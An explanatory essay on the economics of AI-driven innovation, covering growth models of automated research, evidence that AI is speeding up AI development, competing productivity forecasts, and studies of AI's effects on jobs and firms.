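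Aghion and Howitt defend their approach mainly as the first theory of economy-wide growth that researchers could test against large datasets on individual firms. The basic model predicts that economies grow faster where new firms and products replace old ones more often. A later version by Tor Jakob Klette and Samuel Kortum, in which firms gain and lose product lines, also explains why most firms are small, older firms tend to be larger, and small firms close more often.

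The theory has also changed in response to evidence, which is a strength. Its first prediction about competition, for example, was replaced by an inverted U after British data contradicted it. But the new prediction is harder to refute, because an inverted U is compatible with a positive, negative or missing relationship, depending on which part of the curve an industry is on. Facts about the size and age of firms don't settle the dispute between the branches either, because evolutionary models can reproduce many of them too.

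The reply answers the criticism that the models are too abstract to test, but not that they leave out new industries. Known odds and a fixed market are reasonable simplifications for questions such as whether a merger between two AI developers would reduce research, and the growth models give clearer answers to them. The models are much less useful for predicting which industries AI will create, because they assume that no new industries appear.

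## What happens to innovation when AI does part of the research?

In the Aghion–Howitt model, people do all the research, so the model can only represent AI as a tool that makes each researcher more productive. But AI now writes code for experiments, searches for proofs and suggests which molecules to test. If it takes over such tasks completely, the number of researchers may no longer limit how many ideas an economy produces.

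### An invention that produces inventions

In the 1950s the economist Zvi Griliches described hybrid corn as the invention of a method of inventing. Breeders could repeat the method in every farming region to produce a variety suited to the local soil and climate. Cockburn, Henderson and Stern (2018), in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Innovation*, argued that deep learning may be another such method, but with uses in many sciences. They found that research on learning methods had shifted towards practical applications since about 2009. They also worried that companies would race to control the data these methods need.

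Martin Weitzman's *Recombinant Growth* (1998) helps explain why a general tool for prediction could have such wide effects. Weitzman treated new ideas as combinations of older ones, much like Schumpeter's "new combinations". Edison, for instance, got the idea of lighting homes with electricity by combining his light bulb with the way gas companies distributed gas. Ten ideas can form 45 pairs, 100 ideas 4,950, and 1,000 ideas 499,500. There are soon more combinations than anyone could try, so Weitzman thought growth depends less on having ideas than on working out which combinations are useful.

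AI can help by ranking candidates for testing. Suppose 10 out of 1,000 possible battery materials work. A laboratory that picks at random needs about 100 tests for each success. If AI selects 50 candidates and 5 of them work, the laboratory needs only about 10 tests for each success. But the laboratory still has to run those tests, and AI may not make them faster.

### The slowest tasks

Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, a working paper from 2017, examine what happens when AI takes over some research tasks but not others. Their equation for producing ideas can be written as

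growth of *A* = *R* / *A*^*h*

where *A* is productivity, *R* is research effort and *h* is how quickly ideas get harder to find. If *h* is 0, a constant effort produces constant growth. If *h* is positive, each advance makes the next one harder, and growth slows unless research effort keeps increasing.

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) measured this in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* The number of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two years, but by the 2010s each doubling took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Growth per researcher fell by about 7% a year while the number of transistors grew by about 35%, which gives an *h* of 0.07 / 0.35, or 0.2. For the American economy as a whole, growth per researcher fell by about 5% a year while productivity grew by about 1.6%, so *h* was about 3.

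Research effort combines many tasks:

*R* = (average of *X*^*ρ* over all tasks)^(1/*ρ*)

Here *X* is the amount of each task that gets done. The value of *ρ* determines how easily more of one task can make up for less of another, which economists call the elasticity of substitution. Suppose AI speeds up half of the tasks and people do the others at the old speed. Research effort, which was 1 before AI, becomes:

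| How easily tasks replace one another | AI is 10 times as fast | AI is 1,000 times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| With difficulty (elasticity 0.5, *ρ* = −1) | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| Moderately (elasticity 1) | 3.2 | 31.6 |
| Perfectly (*ρ* = 1) | 5.5 | 500.5 |

In the first row, AI can at most double the speed of research, however good it becomes, because people still have to do the remaining tasks. Aghion and colleagues call such bottlenecks "weak links" and consider an elasticity below 1 the natural case. With an elasticity above 1, an economy could do research without researchers, and building more machines alone would already have made growth explode.

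With weak links, a single round of automation raises productivity but doesn't permanently raise its growth rate, unless *h* is 0. Continuing automation can do so. If 100 researchers share 100 tasks and AI takes over 90 of them, ten people can work on each remaining task. In the long run,

growth of *A* = (growth in researchers + growth from automation) / *h*

If *h* is 3 and the number of researchers rises by 4.5% a year, productivity grows by 1.5%. If automation adds the equivalent of another 3% a year, growth rises to 2.5%.

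In *AI and Our Economic Future*, Charles Jones thinks AI could well push American growth above its long-run rate of about 2%, but he expects weak links to slow any acceleration. A desktop computer has 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s, but people have not become 100 million times as productive.

### When no researchers are needed

Full automation removes the weak links. In the simplest version, twice as good a technology does twice as much research, so *R* equals *A* and

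growth of *A* = *A*^(1 − *h*)

If *h* is below 1, growth keeps accelerating and productivity becomes infinite in finite time. No real economy could do that, so the result is better understood as very fast growth that lasts until something outside the model, such as energy, runs short. Aghion and colleagues show that even partial automation can produce the same result if the elasticity is exactly 1.

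With the value of *h* measured for chips, 0.2, each doubling of *A* makes growth about 1.7 times as fast, but with the value measured for the whole economy, 3, each doubling cuts growth to a quarter. AI software may resemble chips, in which case AI could improve explosively while the rest of the economy did not. But a technology that does all the research might also do most of the other work, and economies could then afford far more computers for research than this simple version allows.

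Aghion and colleagues also describe a case in which AI could slow growth or even end it. If some research steps still need people and AI makes the others much faster, innovators may lose their markets so quickly that nobody pays for the work that people must do.

### Combining distant ideas

*Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) combines Weitzman's theory with creative destruction. It represents knowledge as a network in which similar ideas are close together. Combining distant ideas fails more often but brings larger gains when it succeeds. For example, doctors adopted the image-processing algorithms that astronomers had used to correct blurred pictures from the Hubble Space Telescope.

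A firm chooses the distance *d* between the ideas it tries to combine. Its chance of success and its payoff are

chance = exp(−*β* × *d* / *P*)

payoff = *d*^*η*

where *P* is the power of AI in research, *β* is how quickly distance reduces the chance of success, and *η*, which is below 1, is how strongly distance raises the payoff. The best distance is then *P* × *η* / *β*, so twice as powerful an AI leads firms to combine ideas that are twice as far apart.

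The same AI also helps rivals. Cheaper research attracts more firms, and they replace each innovator sooner. Bazzichi and colleagues argue that shorter monopolies discourage ambitious projects. In their model, this happens because a successful combination of distant ideas also creates shortcuts between fields, which help rivals find the next innovation. Without these shortcuts, a shorter monopoly would reduce the value of near and distant ideas in the same proportion.

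Suppose these shortcuts double the rate at which rivals replace the innovator. In the earlier Aghion–Howitt example, doubling that rate from 10% to 20% a year cut the value of an innovation by 40%, but doubling it from 1% to 2% at the same interest rate would cut the value by only 14%. Firms therefore avoid distant ideas more when they have many rivals.

In the algebra, better AI can make research more or less ambitious overall, because it helps both a firm and its rivals, and these two effects work in opposite directions. In the simulations, the help to the firm always outweighed the help to its rivals when AI became more productive. But a falling price of AI drew in so many firms that they chose closer ideas, and knowledge grew more slowly than when the price rose along with knowledge. This is worrying because AI has been getting cheaper quickly.

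### Where the predicted collapse comes from

The paper's most striking prediction is that fully automated research would stop producing new knowledge. It follows from the formula for AI's power:

*P* = *m*^*φ* × *α*^*κ* × (1 − *α*)^(1 − *κ*)

Here *m* is the productivity of AI, *φ* is how strongly productivity raises its power, and *α* is the share of research tasks that AI does. The last parameter, *κ*, is the share at which AI's power peaks. With *m* fixed at 1, the formula gives:

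| Share of tasks AI does (*α*) | Power if *κ* = 0.5 | Power if *κ* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.30 | 0.12 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 90% | 0.30 | 0.72 |
| 99% | 0.10 | 0.63 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 |

At full automation, 1 − *α* is zero, so the power is zero no matter how good the AI is. The best distance is then zero too. This collapse is built into the model as an assumption, so it isn't a finding.

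Bazzichi and colleagues have two reasons for making AI's power fall at high levels of automation. AI may favour well-studied fields with plenty of data, and firms that use similar AI tools may all pursue the same ideas. Both could plausibly reduce novelty, but neither implies that it disappears. A formula in which power fell to 0.2 at full automation would fit both reasons equally well.

The formula gives a power of zero in both the top and bottom rows of the table. With no AI, this would imply that Edison could not have combined the light bulb with anything. Bazzichi and colleagues exclude both extremes by restricting *α* to values between 0 and 1, yet they draw a conclusion from one of them. Near full automation, the model also violates a condition they use to guarantee that a best distance exists.

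Between the extremes, the result depends on numbers that the paper does not estimate. Novelty peaks when AI does half of the tasks if *κ* is 0.5, and when it does 90% if *κ* is 0.9. AI is also likely to improve as it takes over more tasks. With *κ* and *φ* both at 0.5, AI that does 90% of the tasks needs to be 2.8 times as productive to match the power it had at 50%. At 99%, it needs to be about 25 times as productive, which is a large but not impossible increase.

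Models differ on how researchers respond as AI becomes more capable. In a 2025 model by the economist Joshua Gans, which Bazzichi and colleagues discuss, modest AI leads researchers to fill gaps between things they already know, and more capable AI leads them to explore. Bazzichi and colleagues' own model has nearly the reverse order.

### Proofs of open problems

Mathematics is a good place to look for a collapse of novelty because AI now does so much of the work there. In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026) explains that the proof also settles two other central conjectures. Such a result is hard to describe as a small step in a crowded field, so it counts against a strong version of the claim that novelty is collapsing.

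But people had stated the conjecture 35 years earlier and explained why it mattered. The proof shows that AI can solve a very hard problem, not that it can choose which new problems are worth solving. Mathematics also has fewer weak links than most research, because it needs no laboratory or patients and a computer can check a formal proof.

Important proofs can also be far from any product. Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026), in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, refuted two standard assumptions about how fast computers can solve certain problems. An internal Anthropic model produced the proof, and the two researchers simplified and strengthened it. One of the problems is to find three numbers in a list that add up to zero. Researchers had assumed that the time this takes grows with the square of the list's length, but the new method lowers the exponent from 2 to 1.9992.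 For a list of a billion numbers, that saves less than 2% of the steps, even if the new method has no overhead. The proof is important because other theoretical results relied on the old assumption, but the saving is too small to matter to a software company.

### Research inside AI companies

AI companies have more direct evidence about automated research, because they use their own models to build the next ones. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how well coding agents, which are AI systems that carry out programming work on their own, do the tasks its researchers give them. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports these estimates of how often the agents succeeded without human help:

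| Research task | Earlier | Latest |
|---|---|---|
| Would take a person 2–4 hours | 23% (March) | 46% (October) |
| Would take a person 4–8 hours | 13% (March) | 35% (October) |
| Monitoring training runs | – | 79% (August–October) |
| Writing code that runs models for users | – | 25% (August–October) |

The increase since March is large, but part of it may come from researchers learning which tasks to hand over. The gap between 79% and 25% looks like the effect of weak links. If a project had five tasks of two to four hours each, and each task succeeded independently 46% of the time, about 2% of projects would finish without help. People would have to find and repair the failures in the rest.

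The amount of time agents run is a less useful measure of progress. OpenAI's agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every human workday, but Popular AI (2026) points out in *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* that this figure measures running time, not discoveries. An agent that spends all night on a bad idea also raises the figure.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tried to measure the result of the research instead. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models on a combined index of tests had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half (95% range 1.5 to 2.8). Other analyses of the tests gave estimates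 from 1.1 to 2.9, and the estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models.

METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR is confident that faster growth in computing power does not explain the change. Outsiders can't fully check METR's reasoning because Anthropic, to avoid helping competitors, redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026).

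Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, worked out how much AI must be helping the researchers if it has doubled the overall rate of progress. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. Her calculation has three steps:

1. Models improve through more computing power and through better algorithms. If only the algorithms are improving faster, they must be improving two to three times as fast to double the total.
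2. Better algorithms take both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and the elasticity is 1, labour must become four to nine times as productive.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the figure may now be about ten.

Anthropic's staff gave a similar estimate of about twelve. But Cotra's figure is only as reliable as METR's. If progress is 1.4 times as fast, the first two steps give a gain of about three. A survey at OpenAI also suggests a smaller gain. The median researcher there would give up 40% of the team's staff to keep the coding agents. Taken literally, this means 60 people with agents are worth 100 without them, so agents raise the value of each person's work by about two thirds. Both figures are based on opinion, and the two companies may differ, but a gain of two thirds is much smaller than a tenfold gain.

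METR's result suggests that weak links have not yet stopped AI research from accelerating. If extra labour were useless without extra computing power, faster researchers would have only waited longer for their experiments. Lorica reports that METR also found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. Cotra warns that if faster research keeps producing AI that speeds up research even more, simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. In the equation from Aghion and colleagues, that requires the difficulty of finding new ideas about AI to rise only slowly.

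The tests behind METR's estimate mostly have clear answers, which makes them easier to train for than open-ended research. The results show that progress in building models that do well on such tasks sped up, but they can't show that AI finds more original ideas or that other sciences would speed up as much.

### Does AI narrow the range of research?

*Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measures the range of topics in 41.3 million natural science papers by comparing the similarity of their text. Papers that used AI covered a range about 4.6% narrower than papers that did not. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not, though this may be because productive scientists were more likely to adopt it.

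This supports the streetlight effect, but a narrowing of 4.6% is modest. Most of the papers were also written before language models, when using AI usually required a large dataset on the topic. A chatbot can help in a field with little data, so the effect could now be weaker. It could also be stronger, because millions of people ask the same few models for ideas.

In *Scientific production in the era of large language models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) report some signs of broadening. They studied papers posted before publication (preprints) in three large repositories. Researchers who used language models wrote more papers and drew on more varied earlier work. The two studies are compatible, since someone can read more widely and still work on a popular topic. In Weitzman's account, though, new combinations start with wider reading.

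A third paper should no longer count as evidence. Aidan Toner-Rodgers, then a doctoral student at MIT, reported in *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* (2024) that AI had greatly increased discoveries at a company's materials laboratory, mostly for scientists with good judgement. In May 2025 MIT said it had no confidence in the paper's data or findings. Bazzichi and colleagues still cited the paper in March 2026 for the uneven gains and the streetlight effect. Their equations don't depend on it, but it was part of their case for assuming that too much AI reduces novelty.

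### From results to products

Bazzichi and colleagues also cite research on medicines, which is closer to new products. AI sped up discovery most for drugs of medium novelty and at firms that knew the field well enough to reject false leads. The finding about firms fits the idea of absorptive capacity, and the finding about novelty suggests that AI had not yet made the most radical drugs much easier to find. A promising molecule must also go through trials in patients, which take years however quickly AI finds it.

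Software has fewer such delays, but finding something people want can still be a weak link. Commenting on a post by Thomas Kwa on the forum LessWrong, one participant wrote that AI let their team test more product ideas at lower cost, but that the team found good ones about as often as before. This is one person's impression, and a team in another market might find otherwise.

AI developers can turn research into products unusually quickly because they can sell a better model almost at once. Faster research at Anthropic or OpenAI therefore reaches customers sooner than faster research on batteries or medicines. But the result is usually a better version of an existing product, and neither the task completion figures nor METR's index counts new kinds of products or the firms that make them.

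## How much has AI added to productivity and jobs so far?

AI companies are improving their models quickly, but the rest of the economy gains only when other firms find good uses for them. American output per hour grew by 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. In March the bureau estimated that growth had averaged 2.2% a year since the current business cycle began at the end of 2019. ChatGPT did not exist for the first half of that period, so AI has not yet visibly raised the growth rate, a delay many economists expected.

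### Why the gains come late

Manuel Trajtenberg, who helped name general-purpose technologies, built a model of this delay with Elhanan Helpman in the 1990s. A new technology is little use at first without complementary inputs, such as machines designed for it and people who can run them. Some workers leave production to develop these inputs while firms still make goods with the old technology, so output stagnates or even falls. In the second phase, there are enough inputs for the new technology to outperform the old one, so firms switch to it, and output and wages rise.

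The economic historian Paul David described such a delay in American factories. A steam engine turned a long shaft that drove the machines through belts, so the machines had to stand in rows alongside it. Early buyers of electric motors often used one large motor to turn the same shaft, which left the factory much as it was. Later, each machine got its own small motor, and owners could arrange machines in the order of the work, which led to the assembly line. David linked the spread of these motors to about half of the acceleration in American manufacturing productivity in the 1920s.

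Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, retell this history and put the delay at about thirty years. They count from the rise of machine learning in the 1990s, which would bring AI's gains in the next few years. This estimate depends on the starting date, since counting from ChatGPT would put the gains in the 2050s.

Part of the delay may also come from how statisticians measure investment. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson call the resulting pattern the productivity J-curve. Suppose a firm's 100 workers make goods worth €10 million a year. The firm takes ten workers off production for a year to connect its records, train colleagues and redesign the work around AI. Sales fall to €9 million, so measured productivity falls by 10%. But the statistics leave out the improvements those ten workers made to the company's organisation, which are worth perhaps €1 million.

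All 100 then return to production and sales reach €10.8 million, so measured productivity is 8% above its starting point. But the reorganisation was an investment, and like a machine it has to earn back its cost over several years. If that requires €0.2 million a year, the true gain is 6%. The official figures are therefore too low at first and too high later. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors calculated that counting such investment related to earlier computer hardware and software would have put American productivity 15.9% above the official level at the end of 2017.

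Weak productivity figures can't confirm that a J-curve is under way without a later rise, because a firm that wasted the €1 million would have had the same drop in sales in the first year. In February, Fortune (2026) quoted Brynjolfsson as saying that the United States was entering a "harvest phase", though he wanted several more periods of growth to confirm it.

### Why two forecasts differ tenfold

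Two well-known forecasts from 2024 use the same formula:

productivity gain = share of the economy's tasks affected × average cost saving

Productivity here means *A* in Solow's equation, which allows for capital as well as labour. The formula follows from a theorem by the economist Charles Hulten. For example, if haircuts make up 1% of the economy and become 20% cheaper to provide, productivity across the whole economy rises by 0.2%.

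Acemoglu (2024), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, built his estimate in four steps:

1. GPT-4 had rated 19,265 work tasks in a study by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues. Acemoglu kept those in which AI could affect more than half of the activities. Weighted by wages, they came to 20% of the economy.
2. A study of image recognition found that firms could profitably automate 23% of the tasks it could do. Acemoglu applied this to all of AI, which leaves 4.6% of the economy.
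3. In one experiment ChatGPT made writing 40% faster, and in a customer service company an AI assistant made staff 14% faster. The average is 27%.
4. Labour makes up 53.5% of the cost of these tasks, so the overall saving is 14.4%.

Multiplying 4.6% by 14.4% gives a productivity gain of 0.66% over ten years, or less than 0.07 percentage points a year. Acemoglu then lowered this to 0.53% because the experiments used tasks that are easy for AI to learn. He was still giving a figure of roughly 0.55% in June 2026, according to *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

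Aghion and Bunel put other numbers into the formula:

| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | How many times larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks AI could affect | 20% | 60% | 3.0 |
| Share of those where AI would be profitable | 23% | 50% | 2.2 |
| Saving in labour costs | 27% | 40% | 1.5 |
| Labour's share of costs | 53.5% | 57% | 1.1 |
| Gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% | 10.3 |

The first two rows, which together give the share of tasks affected, account for about four fifths of the gap in proportional terms. Neither economist's choice is very well supported. The 60% figure comes from a study of the abilities that jobs require, but a job can require abilities that AI has and still consist mostly of tasks that AI can't do. A nurse, for example, writes reports but also lifts patients. The 60% figure is probably too high as a share of tasks.

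But the 23% looks too low. It assumes that the cost of using AI stays the same, and it is based on computer vision. A bakery has to pay engineers to set up a camera that inspects its loaves, whereas its office staff can use a chatbot straight away. Aghion and Bunel's 50% assumes that computing costs fall by 22% a year. A fall of 50% a year would raise the share to about 80%. Even then, Acemoglu's other inputs give a productivity gain of only 2.3% over ten years.

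Acemoglu wrote that his result would change much only if AI affected a larger share of tasks. That was reasonable in 2024, when the experiments tested AI as a helper to workers. AI agents can now finish some tasks without a person, which could save far more than 27% of the labour in those tasks. If AI were profitable in 80% of Acemoglu's exposed tasks and cut their labour costs by 80%, the productivity gain would be 6.8%, the same as Aghion and Bunel's estimate. This is a possibility rather than a forecast, because nobody has measured savings of that size across a whole economy.

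Data on how people use AI have produced larger estimates. *AI Economics* (2026), a blog post that compares the methods, reports that Anthropic applied much the same framework to conversations with Claude and estimated 0.7 to 1.8 percentage points a year. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the result because it sells Claude. The savings also may not apply to the rest of people's work, because they bring Claude the tasks it does well.

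Aghion and Bunel also tried a simpler approach, assuming that AI will raise productivity growth about as much as earlier technologies did. Productivity growth in Europe rose from 1.8% a year before the First World War to 3.1% during the wave of electrification after it, a gain of 1.3 percentage points. In the United States, it rose from 1.4% to 2.2% with the spread of computers and the internet, a gain of 0.8 points. They attribute the whole of each increase to the technology, although a lot else changed in those years.

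In both cases growth later fell back, and Aghion and Bunel expect the same of AI once most firms have adopted it. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) compares this kind of effect to that of the light bulb, which permanently raised output per hour but made it grow faster only while the bulb was spreading. AI could raise growth for longer if it keeps speeding up research.

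Forecasts based on investment fall in the same range. According to a lecture announcement by MS2Discovery, a Canadian research institute, Jonathan Haskel of Imperial College London and his co-authors use spending on software, data and research to forecast that AI will add up to one percentage point a year to growth in output per hour in the United States and about 0.3 in Europe. Moll and Imas (2026) go further in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, suggesting 4% to 5% as a reasonable baseline for yearly economic growth over the next 10 to 15 years, but they consider rates above 10% extremely unlikely.

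### The missing industries

Hulten's formula starts from the tasks people already do, so a forecast of electricity's effects made with it in 1900 could have counted cheaper lighting and milling, but not radio or the refrigerator. Acemoglu lists new tasks as one of the ways AI can raise productivity, but he leaves them out of his calculation and says that larger gains will probably depend on them.

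The omission could matter a lot. If 1% of workers moved to new industries and produced 50% more there than in their old jobs, output would rise by 0.5%, nearly as much as Acemoglu's whole estimate. The comparison with past waves includes the industries that electricity and computers created, but it doesn't count them separately, and it isn't evidence that AI will create as many.

New products can also raise output without making people better off. Acemoglu's examples are manipulative advertising and AI-powered cyberattacks, which lead firms to pay for defences that nobody needed before. In a calculation he calls very speculative, AI raises output by 2% but lowers welfare by 0.72%.

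### What the official figures show

Much of AI's effect on the American economy so far comes from spending on it. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom’s Two Engines*, used the Federal Reserve's economic model to estimate that building data centres had raised output by about 0.3%. The effect is small because the country imports most of the equipment. Including the extra spending encouraged by higher share prices brings the estimate to about 0.6%. Building a data centre adds to output even if its computers are never put to productive use. Furman sees signs of a separate gain in productivity, but calls them debatable and not large.

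Quarterly productivity figures are too erratic to show how much AI has added. Output per hour grew at an annual rate of 5.2% in the third quarter of 2025, but only 0.3% in the first quarter of 2026, revised down from 0.8% (Quartz, 2026). Growth then reached 3.6% in the third quarter of 2026, though it was just 0.3% in manufacturing (Newsroom America, *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026*, 2026).

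Revisions to productivity statistics can be larger than the effects economists are looking for. In March 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics found that Americans had worked fewer hours in 2024 and 2025 than it had estimated, while the output figures did not change. This raised average productivity growth over the business cycle from 2.0% to 2.2% a year. The revision is about three times the yearly gain Acemoglu predicts, so the statistics could hardly confirm his forecast. Aghion and Bunel's predicted gain of 0.68 percentage points a year would be easier to detect if it lasted several years.

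Economists disagree about what the revised figures mean. Alex Imas, in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, said in March that the figures showed signs of gains from AI. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in the Federal Reserve staff paper *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, think the effect has been small so far and that the recent pickup mostly reflects causes older than generative AI. The timing supports their view, since growth over the past year was no faster than the average for the cycle. AI could still have helped sustain growth as the earlier causes faded, but nobody has shown that it did.

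The information industry, which includes publishing, broadcasting, telecommunications and data centres, is the clearest candidate for an early productivity gain from AI. Its output per worker rose by 13.7% in the year to the second quarter of 2026, compared with 2.17% for the whole economy, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026). But growth since 2010 has averaged 7.68% in the industry and 1.22% in the whole economy, so output per worker rose about 1.8 times as fast as usual in both.

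The industry employs 1.8% of workers but produces roughly 5% of output. An extra six percentage points of growth there would add about 0.3 points to growth in the whole economy. Some of that growth may come from new data centres, which produce a lot with very few staff, rather than from AI that helps people work faster.

The national accounts have no line for AI, so they can't separate these possibilities. Highfill and Samuels (2026), in *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA’s Industry Economic Accounts*, looked for its effects indirectly, by industry. Their main model linked AI to higher productivity, but the result was less robust when they changed their assumptions about when AI became widespread.

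### What happens inside firms

Time saved on a task benefits a firm only if workers put it to good use. If a lawyer spends a tenth of the week on first drafts and AI cuts that time by 40%, it frees 4% of the week. The firm earns more only if the lawyer uses that time for something clients will pay for. Rinehart (2026) made a similar point in testimony to the US Senate's banking committee, adding that quality can fall when people use AI for tasks it does badly.

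Most firms have made limited progress with AI. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026) found that 53% of American employees used AI at work at least a few times a year in the third quarter of 2026, but only 16% used it daily. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, 37% of companies reported any effect on operating profit. Executives increasingly credit AI for productivity when they speak to investors, according to the St. Louis Fed's *AI and Productivity* (2026), but they have an obvious incentive to impress investors.

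The most relevant evidence on growth and new products is older, covering 2010 to 2018. In *Artificial intelligence, firm growth, and product innovation* (2024), Tania Babina, Anastassia Fedyk, Alex He and James Hodson used résumés and job advertisements to measure how many AI specialists worked at listed American companies. A one-standard-deviation increase in a company's share of AI staff was associated with about 20% more sales and 18% more employees over the eight years. Companies with larger increases also registered more trademarks and patented more products, but their sales per worker did not clearly improve.

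Fast-growing companies can afford to hire more AI staff, so growth might lead to AI hiring rather than the reverse. To account for this, Babina and her co-authors used the long-standing recruiting ties between some companies and universities that happened to be strong in AI, and they still found growth. But a company can grow by taking customers from its rivals, and the largest companies gained the most. The study also covers specialists who built prediction systems, not office workers using chatbots. It suggests that AI can help firms through new products before it makes them more efficient, a benefit that a forecast based on cost savings would leave out.

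In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argue that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on changes in people and organisations than on AI's capabilities. They expect those capabilities to keep improving quickly and take seriously the prospect that AI will automate AI research. Their view fits the history of the factory shaft and the gap between how many firms use AI and how many profit from it.

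It may understate the effect of new firms, however, which can organise around AI from the start instead of having to reorganise. David noted that growing industries were among the first to electrify because they were building new factories anyway. If start-ups replace slow incumbents, the economy can change faster than most of its existing firms do. But Égert links weak productivity growth in rich countries since the mid-2000s to less creative destruction and a slower spread of technology from leading firms to the rest. If neither improves, AI's gains may stay with a few firms for a long time.

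### New processes and new products

Neo-Schumpeterian economists distinguish two kinds of innovation when they study jobs. One kind, process innovation, improves how something is made and saves labour. Jobs disappear unless sales grow as fast as output per worker.

A product innovation gives people something new to buy, which can create jobs. If making a new kind of chair employs 30 people and lost sales of older chairs eliminate 10 jobs, employment rises by 20. Pasinetti's argument that growth needs new industries depends on product innovation.

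An AI innovation is often both a product and a process innovation. A coding agent is a new product for Anthropic and a new process for the bank that buys it. The jobs it creates may be at Anthropic, at companies that build data centres, or at a start-up whose product was previously too expensive to develop. The jobs it removes may be at the bank, so a study of only one of these places gives a misleading total.

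*New Frontiers* (2024), by David Autor and colleagues, compares the text of patents with descriptions of occupations to find where new work comes from. Patents that resemble the tasks workers do are likely to automate those tasks, while patents that resemble what an occupation produces are likely to make its services more useful. New job titles appeared mainly in occupations with many patents of the second type. Automation patents reduced demand for labour, and more so after 1980.

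The type of new work also changed. Until 1980, much of it was in mid-paying factory and office jobs. Since then, it has been mostly in well-paid professions and, to a lesser extent, in low-paid services. The data end in 2018, so they can't show whether AI follows the same pattern.

### The mixed evidence on jobs

The recent studies mostly ask whether AI has reduced employment in existing occupations:

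| Country | Study (2026) | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, *No Widespread Displacement* | Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed jobs was 19% below that of their peers |
| France | Banque de France, *Generative AI* | Permanent hiring of young people fell more in exposed occupations, but total headcount did not clearly fall |
| Canada | Statistics Canada, as Head Topics reported | No broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, and youth hiring also fell in jobs with little exposure |

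These results can be reconciled. A firm that expects AI to do more of its work can stop hiring beginners long before it dismisses anyone, so hiring may fall while headcount does not. The Canadian finding is a reason for caution about the other two, because something besides AI was also making it harder for young people to find work. Occupations exposed to AI, such as programming, had hired heavily during the pandemic, so some decline was likely afterwards.

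In Highfill and Samuels's main model, AI was associated with a shift towards younger and less educated workers, the opposite of what the American study of young people would suggest. Highfill and Samuels compared industries, while Brynjolfsson and his co-authors compared occupations, and an industry can hire more young people overall even if it employs fewer young programmers. Carollo and colleagues describe the effects on the labour market as small and somewhat mixed, with some evidence of harm to people early in their careers.

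None of these studies measures employment in industries that AI created. They sort people by existing occupations or industries, so a 24-year-old programmer who joins an AI start-up counts as someone in a job exposed to AI. Carollo and colleagues report that companies that build AI models now account for a noticeable part of the software industry's output, but these companies have few employees for their revenue, so their output is a poor guide to how many jobs they provide.

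The closest evidence comes from a study by Giacomo Damioli, Vincent Van Roy, Dániel Vértesy and Marco Vivarelli, which followed more than 3,500 companies with AI patents from 2000 to 2016. Companies that patented more AI inventions later employed more people, as the theory of product innovation predicts. But most were in existing industries, and the study did not count jobs lost at their customers or competitors.

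A better count would have to identify firms whose main product depends on AI and track their staff, including where those people had worked before. Official industry categories make this difficult because the United States, Canada and Mexico revise their shared list only every five years, and a company that sells an AI tutor could reasonably count as software or education.

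## How do finance and government affect whether a new industry lasts?

An AI start-up often has to pay engineers and rent computers years before its sales cover the cost. In Schumpeter's early account, banks create new credit to fund this kind of spending. An entrepreneur setting up the first power looms, for example, has no income from them yet, so he borrows to hire workers and buy materials that other firms would otherwise have used. Schumpeter insisted that the lender bears the risk, because it loses the money if the looms fail.

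In *Finance and technical change*, Perez (2004) complains that most of Schumpeter's followers studied the entrepreneur and neglected the banker. She traces this to Schumpeter himself, who saw the banker mainly as a go-between and treated reckless lending as an accident outside his theory. Perez thinks radical innovations need bold lenders, because cautious ones judge a project by the standards of older industries. For example, the American banker J. P. Morgan financed Edison in 1878 but later turned down Henry Ford because he thought cars were toys for the rich.

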